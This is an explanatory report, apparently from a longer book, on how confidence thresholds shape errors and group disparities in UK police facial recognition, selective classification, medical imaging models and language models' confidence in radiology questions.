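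The threshold also affects how far an officer should trust a match. Suppose that one in ten people the police search for is in the gallery, and the threshold is 0.80. Of 100 searches for Black women, about ten would return the right person and nine would return only false matches. Nearly half of the searches with a potential match would be misleading, compared with about 1% for White women. The same score can be much stronger evidence for one group than for another, and the hospital's risk score had a similar problem with calibration within groups.

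### How few errors lie behind the rates

The laboratory published rates instead of counts, but the counts can be estimated. Of the 401 volunteers, 168 were white, so they probably accounted for about 1,640 of the 3,914 searches with no true match. A rate of 0.04% would mean less than one false match, so the real number was almost certainly one. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the rate, was also 0.04%, as it would be if one person accounted for all the errors.

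This makes any ratio based on the White rate very uncertain. At 0.80, Black women had nearly 100 times the false positive rate of White women, but one more false match for a White woman could have halved that ratio. The disparity itself is much better established, because the same method gives about 60 false matches for Black volunteers, nearly all of them women, and about 40 for Asian volunteers. At 0.75, White volunteers also had about 40 false matches, and the Black rate was still ten times the White rate. At 0.70, it was just over four times as high. The relative gap between Black and White volunteers grew as the threshold moved further into the tail, even though false matches became rarer for everyone.

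The searches also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, and someone who looks like a person in the gallery may be falsely matched in several of their photographs. For Black women, the standard error was 2.6 percentage points, about twice what it would have been with independent searches, so their roughly 590 searches provided about as much evidence as 130 independent ones.

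At a threshold of 0.85, hit rates for Black and White subjects in these images were nearly equal and false matches were rare. But Black women still had a false positive rate of 1.2%, or about seven false matches, while White women had none. The National Physical Laboratory judged the differences at this threshold too small to be statistically significant. Under one of its criteria, a system can count as equitable if differences between groups are not significant, which is easier to satisfy in a small test than in a large one. Even at 0.90, the false positive rate for Black women could be as high as 0.5% by the 3/n rule, and higher once repeated photographs are taken into account.

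### How police searches differ from the test

The volunteers' photographs were much better than many police images. Faces were in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and photographers usually took another picture if the first was blurred. Some volunteers wore hats or sunglasses, and lighting and backgrounds varied, but none came from a security camera. Police often search with images from CCTV, doorbells or dashcams.

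Critics have made a similar complaint about the images in American tests. NIST replies that large differences in false matches occur even with high-quality photographs. Poor images cause more missed matches, but their effect on differences in false matches depends on the algorithm. The laboratory's use of good photographs therefore doesn't explain the disparity it found, although its hit rates may be higher than police would get in practice.

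The test gallery was also only about a hundredth of the size of the national database. If the simple formula held, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would rise to about 19% in a gallery of 19 million, and the overall rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 would rise to about 94%. These figures illustrate that a low rate in a small gallery does not guarantee a low rate in a large one. They are not estimates, because the national database has a different mix of people and the Cognitec software may not follow the formula.

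False matches also depend on who the police search for. With equal numbers of probes from each group and no threshold, the top candidate in searches with no true match was a Black woman 20% of the time and a White man 13% of the time. A threshold of 0.70 lowered these figures to about 13% and 1% of searches, a much larger reduction for White men.

The National Physical Laboratory then adjusted the mix of probes to match police arrests. At the same threshold, White men made up 29% of the false top candidates but 69% of the arrests in the calculation. Black women made up 9% of the false top candidates and only 1% of the arrests. Most false top candidates were still men, because police arrest far more men than women. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect the final list more than bias in the algorithm does.

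### Similar differences in American tests

NIST has found the same general pattern in many companies' algorithms. False matches tend to be more common for African and Asian people, women, the very young and the old, though there are exceptions. In the British test, however, the oldest group had the fewest false matches. NIST found that missed match rates usually differ much less between groups.

NIST compares demographic groups defined by sex and region of birth. One algorithm had a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. Part of that gap arose because the gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women. Adjusting for this would leave the chance of a false match per comparison about 60 times as high for East Asian women. Another algorithm kept the differences between groups to no more than a factor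 of three. Developers can therefore reduce these disparities, but a buyer needs results by group to know whether they have.

### Police chiefs raise the threshold, then lower it

Police leaders knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

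Those figures show how many leads were lost after the change, but not how many of the leads were correct. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the hit rate only from 99% to 92%. The much larger fall in leads from police searches could mean that many of the lost leads were false. It could also mean that true matches in poor images had lower scores and no longer reached the threshold. To find out which, the police could have followed up a sample of the lost leads and counted how many identified the right person.

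The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use in late 2025. But the Home Office said that at the operational setting, the software found more than 99% of people who were in the test gallery. In the laboratory's results, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, and the differences in false matches were large at those thresholds.

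The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarification.

### Human review and the 2026 inspection

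The Home Office argued that human review protects people from the algorithm's errors. A trained operator looks at the candidates, and an investigating officer then checks any match the operator confirms. Officers must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other evidence before they act. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. Nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match.

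Review probably catches many errors, but the laboratory did not test it. Review is harder than an ordinary comparison of two strangers because the software has selected the most similar faces from millions of photographs, so a false candidate is likely to look a lot like the person in the probe. In an extreme case, two of the test volunteers were identical twins, and their photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person. The laboratory left those comparisons out of its false positive rates.

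The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used retrospective facial recognition. The inspectorate published its results in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises them. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some acted without enough other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces.

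These findings weaken the Home Office's argument, because the safeguard depends on officers knowing what a match means. They don't show how often review fails, and the inspectorate described the worst cases as few. But police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which cites the inspection. That share is higher than the 56% reported before the threshold change in 2024, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of searches, so the rise doesn't show that police had lowered the threshold further.

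In 2025, the inspectorate encouraged wider use by recommending that forces search the available databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. More searches can solve more crimes, but they also produce more false matches if the threshold and the mix of probes stay the same.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and nearly the same gallery. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's, so they can't be compared directly. In searches with a true match, the correct image always came first and scored at least 3,981. The highest score in searches without a true match was 3,051, so any threshold between 3,052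 and 3,981 gave perfect results for every group.

Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although this difference was not statistically significant. At 7,727, the hit rate was 97.4% for Asian subjects, 95.2% for White subjects and 92.5% for Black subjects.

The new algorithm, from Idemia, still had a much smaller gap between Black and White subjects than the old one, from Cognitec, when their overall false positive rates were similar. Idemia's rates were 2.4% for Black subjects and 1.5% for White subjects, with an overall rate of 2.0%. Cognitec's were 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for White subjects, with an overall rate of 2.7%. The improvement therefore came from the algorithm as well as the choice of threshold.

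Perfect results in this test don't guarantee perfect results in police searches. There were no false matches in 3,914 searches, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be almost 0.08%. Under the simple formula, that could become about 8% in a gallery of 19 million images. The highest score for a non-matching face is likely to rise in a larger gallery, while blurred probes may lower the scores of true matches. Either effect could eliminate the range of thresholds at which the algorithm made no errors.

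The Home Office planned to test the replacement algorithm in police work in early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. The November inspection still found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny does not say which algorithm the software used, so we can't tell from this finding whether the replacement was already in use or how well it worked.

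The inspectors also said that the law had not kept up with the technology. A week earlier, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) had set out plans for a statutory framework and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Police can improve their testing without new legislation. NIST recommends running large batches of test searches on the system in use, then setting the threshold to limit false matches for the group that has the most.

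## Classifiers that answer only when confident and the groups they fail

When British police raised the threshold for face matches, searches returned fewer candidates, and in the laboratory's test fewer of them were false. Many classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, make the same trade by answering only when their confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise they abstain, usually so that a person can decide. Researchers call this selective classification. It tends to work well on average, but it can do little for some groups and can even make the answers they receive less accurate.

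### Trading coverage for accuracy

Coverage is the share of cases on which the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 850 right. The hospital then passes the 300 least confident readings, which include 100 of the 150 errors, to a radiologist. Coverage falls from 100% to 70%, and selective accuracy rises from 85% to about 93%, because only 50 of the remaining 700 readings are wrong.

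A plot of accuracy against coverage for a whole test usually looks reassuring. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) plotted a separate curve for each group of cases. They used five datasets, each with a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so a model that learns to recognise blond hair may partly rely on gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men.

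The researchers grouped cases by both the right answer and the shortcut, so blond men were one group and blond women another. They then tracked the group that had the lowest accuracy at full coverage, when the model answers every case.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Shortcut | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Whether hair is blond | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
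| CheXpert-device | Whether there is fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | Words such as "never" | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. But on CelebA, the more confident the model was about someone in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, accuracy rose for every group, but at half coverage the worst group's had gone only from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's had gone from 77% to 95%.

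The pattern was similar under two measures of confidence. The first was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, ran the model ten times with random parts switched off and treated steadier probabilities as a sign of higher confidence.

Jones and colleagues chose these datasets because earlier studies had found that models trained on them learn shortcuts. They also strengthened the shortcut in the X-ray data by selecting training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis 90% of the time. The results therefore show what can happen when a model relies on a shortcut, but not how often models in use do.

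### Why more confidence can mean more errors

The explanation depends on the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Guesses have margins near zero, and confident errors have large negative ones. At a threshold t, the model gives a right answer when the margin is at least t and a wrong answer when it is −t or lower. It abstains on everything in between. If M is the margin and P means probability, then:

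selective accuracy at t = P(M ≥ t) / [P(M ≥ t) + P(M ≤ −t)]

Raising the threshold excludes cases from a wider range of scores around zero. Accuracy on the remaining cases rises if this excludes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The mean margin is 1 in group A and −0.5 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
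|---|---|---|
| Right answers at t = 0, as a share of all cases | 84.1% | 30.9% |
| Wrong answers at t = 0 | 15.9% | 69.1% |
| Right answers at t = 1 | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Wrong answers at t = 1 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Selective accuracy at t = 0 | 84% | 31% |
| Selective accuracy at t = 1 | 96% | 18% |

The higher threshold removes 86% of the wrong answers and only 41% of the right ones in group A, but 55% of the wrong answers and 78% of the right ones in group B. If nine in ten cases come from group A, overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90%. Group B's share of the errors also rises, from a third to 60%, but readers can't see this from overall accuracy alone.

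Jones and colleagues proved a general version for margins whose distribution is symmetric and "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of the cumulative probability never curves upwards below the mean. Bell curves satisfy both conditions, as do equal mixtures of two bell curves with the same spread. For such margins, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the model is right at least half the time at full coverage, and never raises it if the model is right less than half the time. The result still holds when the distribution is skewed, if the skew pushes accuracy in the direction it was already going.

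The theorem does not cover a group that the model usually gets right but whose margins have a long tail of confident errors. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device fit this description. Their accuracy was above 50% at full coverage, but it rose and then fell as the threshold increased.

The same thing can happen to a whole model. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 language models 524 test items and asked each model whether it would keep its answer and bet on it. Most of the models' confidence was at least somewhat informative. But DeepSeek-R1, an older model, answered 85% of all items correctly and only 11% of the tenth in which it expressed the most confidence. The study used one set of tests and one way of asking, so DeepSeek-R1's confidence might be more useful in another format.

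### A fair share of the benefit

A group can gain from abstention and still get less than its share of the benefit. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one, the group-agnostic reference. At every threshold, the reference gives as many right answers and as many wrong answers as the real model, so its average accuracy is the same. But it picks them at random, without regard to group, from all the right and wrong answers the model would give at full coverage. Nobody could deploy it, because it requires knowing in advance which answers are right.

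Suppose group B's mean margin is 0.5 instead of −0.5, and the group still makes up a tenth of the cases. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 now increases its accuracy from 69% to 82%, but under the reference its accuracy would reach 89%. In group B, the real model keeps 22% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right answers, compared with 14% and 59% in group A.

When two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and differ only in their mean, the worse group provably does no better than the reference at any threshold. A group could do better if its margins had a suitable shape, but this is harder when the groups' accuracies are far apart at full coverage. In experiments, the worst groups fell substantially short of the reference.

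### Training for the worst group

If unequal accuracy at full coverage causes the problem, one remedy is to reduce that inequality before adding a threshold. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest. Jones and colleagues found that group DRO made accuracy more even across groups on their datasets. The worst group's accuracy then rose as coverage fell, at close to the reference's rate, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

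The model doesn't need group labels once it is in use, but the developers need them for the training examples. They must therefore know which groups matter and pay someone to label the examples.

Training for the worst group can also make the confidence scores less reliable. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained classifiers on online comments from the same source as CivilComments and grouped the comments by the identity they mentioned. After ordinary training, abstaining on 30% of the comments cut the overall error rate from 5.4% to 0.75%. After group DRO, the error rate rose as the model abstained more, the opposite of what Jones and colleagues had found.

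Group DRO also gave 3.3% of the harmless comments that mentioned white people a probability above 99% of being toxic, while ordinary training gave none of them a score that high. A site that automatically removed comments above that level would have deleted those harmless comments. The test included only 276 comments mentioning white people, harmless or not, so the 3.3% is at most nine comments. Jones and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best, while Surana describes only one, which might explain some of the conflict. A developer who uses group DRO would still need to check each group's accuracy at the intended threshold, not just at full coverage.

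### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

In the CheXpert-device test, the model had to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often drain the fluid through a chest tube, so many X-rays that show the fluid also show a tube, and a model can learn to recognise the tube instead. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube. A correct reading would help these patients most, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated.

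Jones and colleagues knew which patients had a device. A hospital with only the label "effusion" could not have calculated a worst-group rate, because it would not have known the group existed. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One label covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has labeled separately, and the model does badly on some of them.

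Their main example was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with the condition scores higher than a random one without it. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, close to the published result, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Four in five of the pneumothorax X-rays in the test showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients doctors had already treated. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that the labels in this dataset came from radiology reports, not from a check of each image. Label errors may have affected the exact figures.

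A model can also do badly on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. A model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, so it missed about four of them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test set accordingly, but they will miss any they don't think of. A specialist can instead look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest drains. This takes less labelling but may miss rare subgroups. The third way is to have software search for the subgroups.

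### How well automatic searches work

The researchers used k-means clustering to group cases that the model represents similarly, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method barely separated the subgroups that a radiologist had identified. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

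Later researchers developed the idea into slice discovery. A slice is a set of cases that share a recognisable feature and on which the model does badly, such as "collapsed lungs without chest drains". *Domino* (2022), one of the best-known methods, groups images by their content and by the model's errors, then uses a separate model to describe each group in words. The description may not match the real reason for the errors, because the separate model is not involved in the original prediction.

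*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by studying models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "asymmetry", and then base the diagnosis on those concepts. It groups the errors by the concepts that the model got wrong. It recovered well-known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks, but it works only on models that predict concepts first.

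It is easier to score a method on recovering a known bias than on finding a new one. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions. They showed 15 participants slices from two methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and random sets of errors for comparison. Participants described where they thought an object detection model did badly, and the researchers checked each description on new images that matched it. Participants were right more often with the slices than with the random errors. But they often described the same slice differently, and descriptions that fitted more of a slice's images were no more likely to be right.

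This last result could arise because a slice might contain twenty photographs of snowy stop signs that the model missed, when it had recognised hundreds of others. As with the customer letters, a list of failures doesn't give a failure rate. Finding the rate requires testing the model on a fair sample of all the snowy stop signs.

Earlier studies had found that models detected pneumothorax less well in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) searched for hidden subgroups in the data and identified chest drains, which were not equally common in men and women, as a possible cause. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in detection was no longer statistically significant, so much of the gap had come from the drains rather than from sex itself.

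Most of these methods have two limits. Training encourages a network to ignore variations that don't matter to its task, such as differences in how a machine took the image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clusters based on the network's own representations may therefore miss failures that such variations cause. Statistical analysis may also miss kinds of failure that are rare in the test data, as *GH-ESD* (2025) acknowledges about slice discovery in general.

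### Language models and unequal coverage

The 2020 experiments mainly measured how accurate models' answers were. Some groups may also get fewer answers, even if those answers are accurate. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this inequality across 51 languages in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They took 1,000 requests of the kind people make to voice assistants and sent each one, in every language, to three commercial services that return a probability for each possible intention. A company using a threshold of 0.9 would handle a request automatically if the top probability was at least that high and pass it to a person otherwise.

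OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly identified a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese. Its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have received an automatic answer. Across all requests, its coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

Lower accuracy in other languages explains only part of the gap. Among requests that a service classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. The difference favoured English in all 50 comparisons on all three services. At most 8.2% of the automatic answers in any language were wrong, so a company that checked only those answers would have found little to worry about. For gpt-6-luna, checking calibration would not have revealed the gap either. As Yao and colleagues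 point out, a well-calibrated model should be less confident in languages where it is less accurate, so good calibration doesn't guarantee equal confidence.

The requests in this test were originally in English, so awkward translations could have lowered confidence in the other languages. Yao and colleagues also tested 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. Among requests classified correctly in both languages, the English versions still passed more often, by 25 to 33 points.

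Unequal coverage can have causes other than bias. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models predicted how school students would answer mathematics questions and abstained on about 20% of cases. The abstention rate was 19–22% for each gender category but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones, probably because older students get harder questions. Coverage gaps could also be deliberate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions about people it would rather not serve.

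### Separate thresholds and different scores

Giving each language its own confidence threshold did not equalise coverage. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to allow a 5% error rate, English coverage was 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in those languages, so the model had to abstain more often to reach the same accuracy.

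Translating every request into English first worked better, reducing the gap at the 0.9 threshold to about one point among requests classified correctly in both languages. But with thresholds that allowed 5% errors, English still led by 7 to 14 points.

Separate thresholds also need labelled examples from every group. With 83 examples per language, thresholds for gpt-6-luna missed the 5% target in 62% of trials. A stricter procedure sets a threshold only when the data support it with 90% confidence. With 300 examples per language, this procedure succeeded in 63% and 55% of trials on two of the services and in 11% on gpt-6-luna.

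Thresholds for each group are better at controlling errors than at equalising coverage. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small language models on multiple-choice questions with a maximum error rate of 10%. When the mix of questions changed, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded this limit in up to 47% of trials. With thresholds that accounted for question difficulty, two of the models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on the easier of two tests, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder test, the method sometimes resulted in a model answering no questions.

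Changing the confidence score can narrow a coverage gap without changing the model's predictions. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compared two scores for models that match images with written descriptions: the raw score of the best description and its lead over the second best. On Waterbirds, at a target coverage of 80%, using the lead left coverage of the least-covered group 13 to 22 points below the average. Using the raw score reduced this gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

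On NICO++, a collection of photographs of animals and objects in six settings, the raw score raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one model, it worked no better than adding random noise to the lead. Enough noise always evens out coverage, because a model that abstains at random abstains equally often in every group, but it also makes the model's confidence useless. Sahoo and colleagues therefore recommend checking that any new score does better than noise.

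### Personal details that change the answer

A language model may also treat a case differently because of what the prompt reveals about a person. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers added short user biographies to test questions. Three older models, including GPT-4, withheld information more often from users with less education or weaker English.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, examined how mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion affects a model's confidence. They added one sentence with this information to 2,364 medical exam questions, in cases where it should not have affected the answer. They estimated confidence by asking each question ten times and measuring how consistent the answers were.

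Adding that the patient "identifies as homosexual" lowered the accuracy of all nine models, by 0.3 to 7.2 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from adding any sentence at all, because "heterosexual" also lowered accuracy for eight of the nine, though usually by less. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell 3.1 points with "homosexual" and 1.4 with "heterosexual", but its average confidence hardly changed in either case. A rule that sent low-confidence answers to a doctor might therefore have missed many of the extra errors, although Testoni and Calixto did not test one.

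GPT-5.1, the most accurate of the nine, was less sensitive on multiple-choice questions. When it had to answer in its own words, it lost 3.8 points with "homosexual" and 0.6 with "heterosexual". In one case, it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. After the researchers added that the patient identified as homosexual, it attributed the failure to HIV, though nothing in the case supported this, and its confidence remained high.

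## Language models that are confidently wrong

A language model's reply usually comes without a confidence score, so Testoni and Calixto had to estimate confidence from repeated answers. Other methods can give different results. Errors in the upper tail of the confidence distribution are especially dangerous because people are least likely to check high-confidence answers.

### Ways to read a model's confidence

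A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can measure the model's confidence by the probability of the answer's first token or by the gap between the two most probable tokens. These measures take little computation but depend on wording. If a model splits its probability between "sixty" and "60", it looks unsure even though both answers mean the same thing.

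Another method is to ask the model how sure it is. This can be used with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number may have little to do with how often the model is right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) describes such self-reports as often unreliable.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and measure how well the answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, then measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. Generating twenty answers takes far more compute than generating one. Perfect agreement may also only mean that the model makes the same mistake every time.

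### How a small calibration error can hide a tail

To check whether confidence matches accuracy, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the two within each bin. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin.

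Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It is 99% confident in 50 of its answers, but only 60% of those are right. The other 950 answers are perfectly calibrated. The expected calibration error is 50/1,000 × 0.39, or about 0.02, which looks excellent even though the maximum calibration error is 0.39. Someone who trusted the model's confidence would expect at most one error in those 50 answers, but there are 20.

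The maximum error reveals the problem only if the bins are narrow enough. If the 50 answers share a bin with 450 calibrated answers at 95% confidence, the bin's average confidence is 95.4% and its accuracy is 91.5%. The maximum error then falls from 0.39 to 0.039, while the expected error stays at about 0.02. But very narrow bins can show large gaps by chance. In a bin of five answers with a true accuracy of 90%, two or more will be wrong 8% of the time, which would look like a gap of at least 30 points. A maximum calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without the bin boundaries and the number of answers in each bin.

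Neither measure accounts for severity, so the 20 errors would count the same whether they were wrong dates in a pub quiz or missed cancers.

### Confident errors in radiology

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence and potential harm together, using RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled an option high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. One question describes a newborn with scimitar syndrome, in which a vein from the lung drains to the wrong place. Choosing "pulmonary sequestration" is a high-risk error because it would lead to a different operation. Another wrong option is not high-risk because it names an overlapping condition that would not change the treatment.

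The researchers tested 34 models whose weights are public, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered every question under six conditions:

- **No added evidence:** the question and its options alone.
- **Clean evidence:** a short explanation by a radiologist who knew the right answer.
- **Conflicting evidence:** the same explanation plus one distracting sentence.
- **Standard retrieval:** passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.
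- **Agentic retrieval:** a report by software that broke the question down, searched Radiopaedia for evidence on each option and summarised what it found.
- **Maximum context:** as much retrieved text as the model could take in.

Wind and colleagues calculated confidence from repeated samples, 20 for most models and three or five for three of the large ones. They used the formula 1 − H / log(k + 1), where k is the number of options and H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of spread that is zero when all the samples agree. The 1 added to k allows for invalid responses. They counted an answer as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong and clinically risky and had a confidence of at least 0.80.

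Confidence on this scale is not the probability that an answer is right. On a four-option question, a model that splits its 20 samples evenly between two options gets a confidence of 0.57, and it needs at least 19 matching samples to reach 0.80.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added evidence | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
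| Conflicting evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The rates are shares of all 200 questions, averaged over the models. Clean evidence helped every model, but it is a best case that no hospital could reproduce, because whoever wrote the evidence already knew the answer. Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

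Without added evidence, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. If a hospital sent answers with a confidence below 0.80 to a radiologist, it would catch only about a third of the high-risk errors, because about two-thirds were above that level. These fractions are approximate, because the error rates come from a single answer and the overconfidence rates from a majority vote over the samples. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because dangerous overconfidence was still 7.5% at a confidence of 0.95, which requires all 20 samples to agree.

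Across models and conditions, each extra point of accuracy went with about 0.4 points more confidence in wrong answers.

Combining answers helped little. In a test of eight models, taking the most common of several samples changed the average error rates by less than a percentage point. The researchers also had four teams of three models vote. Without added evidence, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions, so a doctor who took a unanimous vote as proof would have been misled on those questions.

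### Why agentic retrieval produced more confident errors

Agentic retrieval raised accuracy by about two points over standard retrieval, but it raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%, as high as with no evidence. Compared with no evidence, agentic retrieval reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 of the 34 models and increased it in 18.

Most of the increase in dangerous overconfidence over standard retrieval came from higher confidence in errors. High-risk errors rose only from 9.6% to 10.3%, but the share of them with a confidence of at least 0.80 rose from roughly 59% to 78%. The researchers repeated the analysis without the 31 questions they had written from Radiopaedia cases. On the remaining 169, the high-risk error rate was 10.2% with either kind of retrieval, but dangerous overconfidence still rose from 6.2% to 8.0%.

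Wind and colleagues did not establish the cause, but their design suggests one. The software wrote one report per question, and all 34 models received it. A single report could therefore correct many models at once or mislead them all, depending on whether it pointed to the right answer or a wrong one.

Results for individual questions fit this explanation. On one chest question, the share of models making a high-risk error rose from 18% with standard retrieval to 100% with agentic retrieval. On a head and neck question, it fell from 53% to zero. Large increases on just four questions raised the average high-risk error rate by 1.4 points, and improvements on other questions offset about half of that.

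The researchers' measure of confidence may also have missed some uncertainty. A model saw the same report each time it answered a question, so its repeated answers could not show whether a second search would have produced a different report. Standard retrieval also used fixed passages, but separate passages may leave more room for disagreement than a finished summary. Running the whole search several times would test this.

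### Fifteen questions with nearly half the high-risk errors

The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. With no added evidence, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. These questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors. On the worst one, about a child's brain scan, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option.

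Some of these questions may be flawed. On the question about the child's brain, 65% of the models still made a high-risk error after reading an explanation that supported the right answer. That question may be unusually difficult, or its wording or official answer may be disputable. On one chest question, by contrast, clean evidence reduced the high-risk error rate from 91% to 3%, which suggests that the models had lacked a particular fact. The 34 models are also not independent, because 11 belong to one family, Qwen, and models from different developers often learn from similar text.

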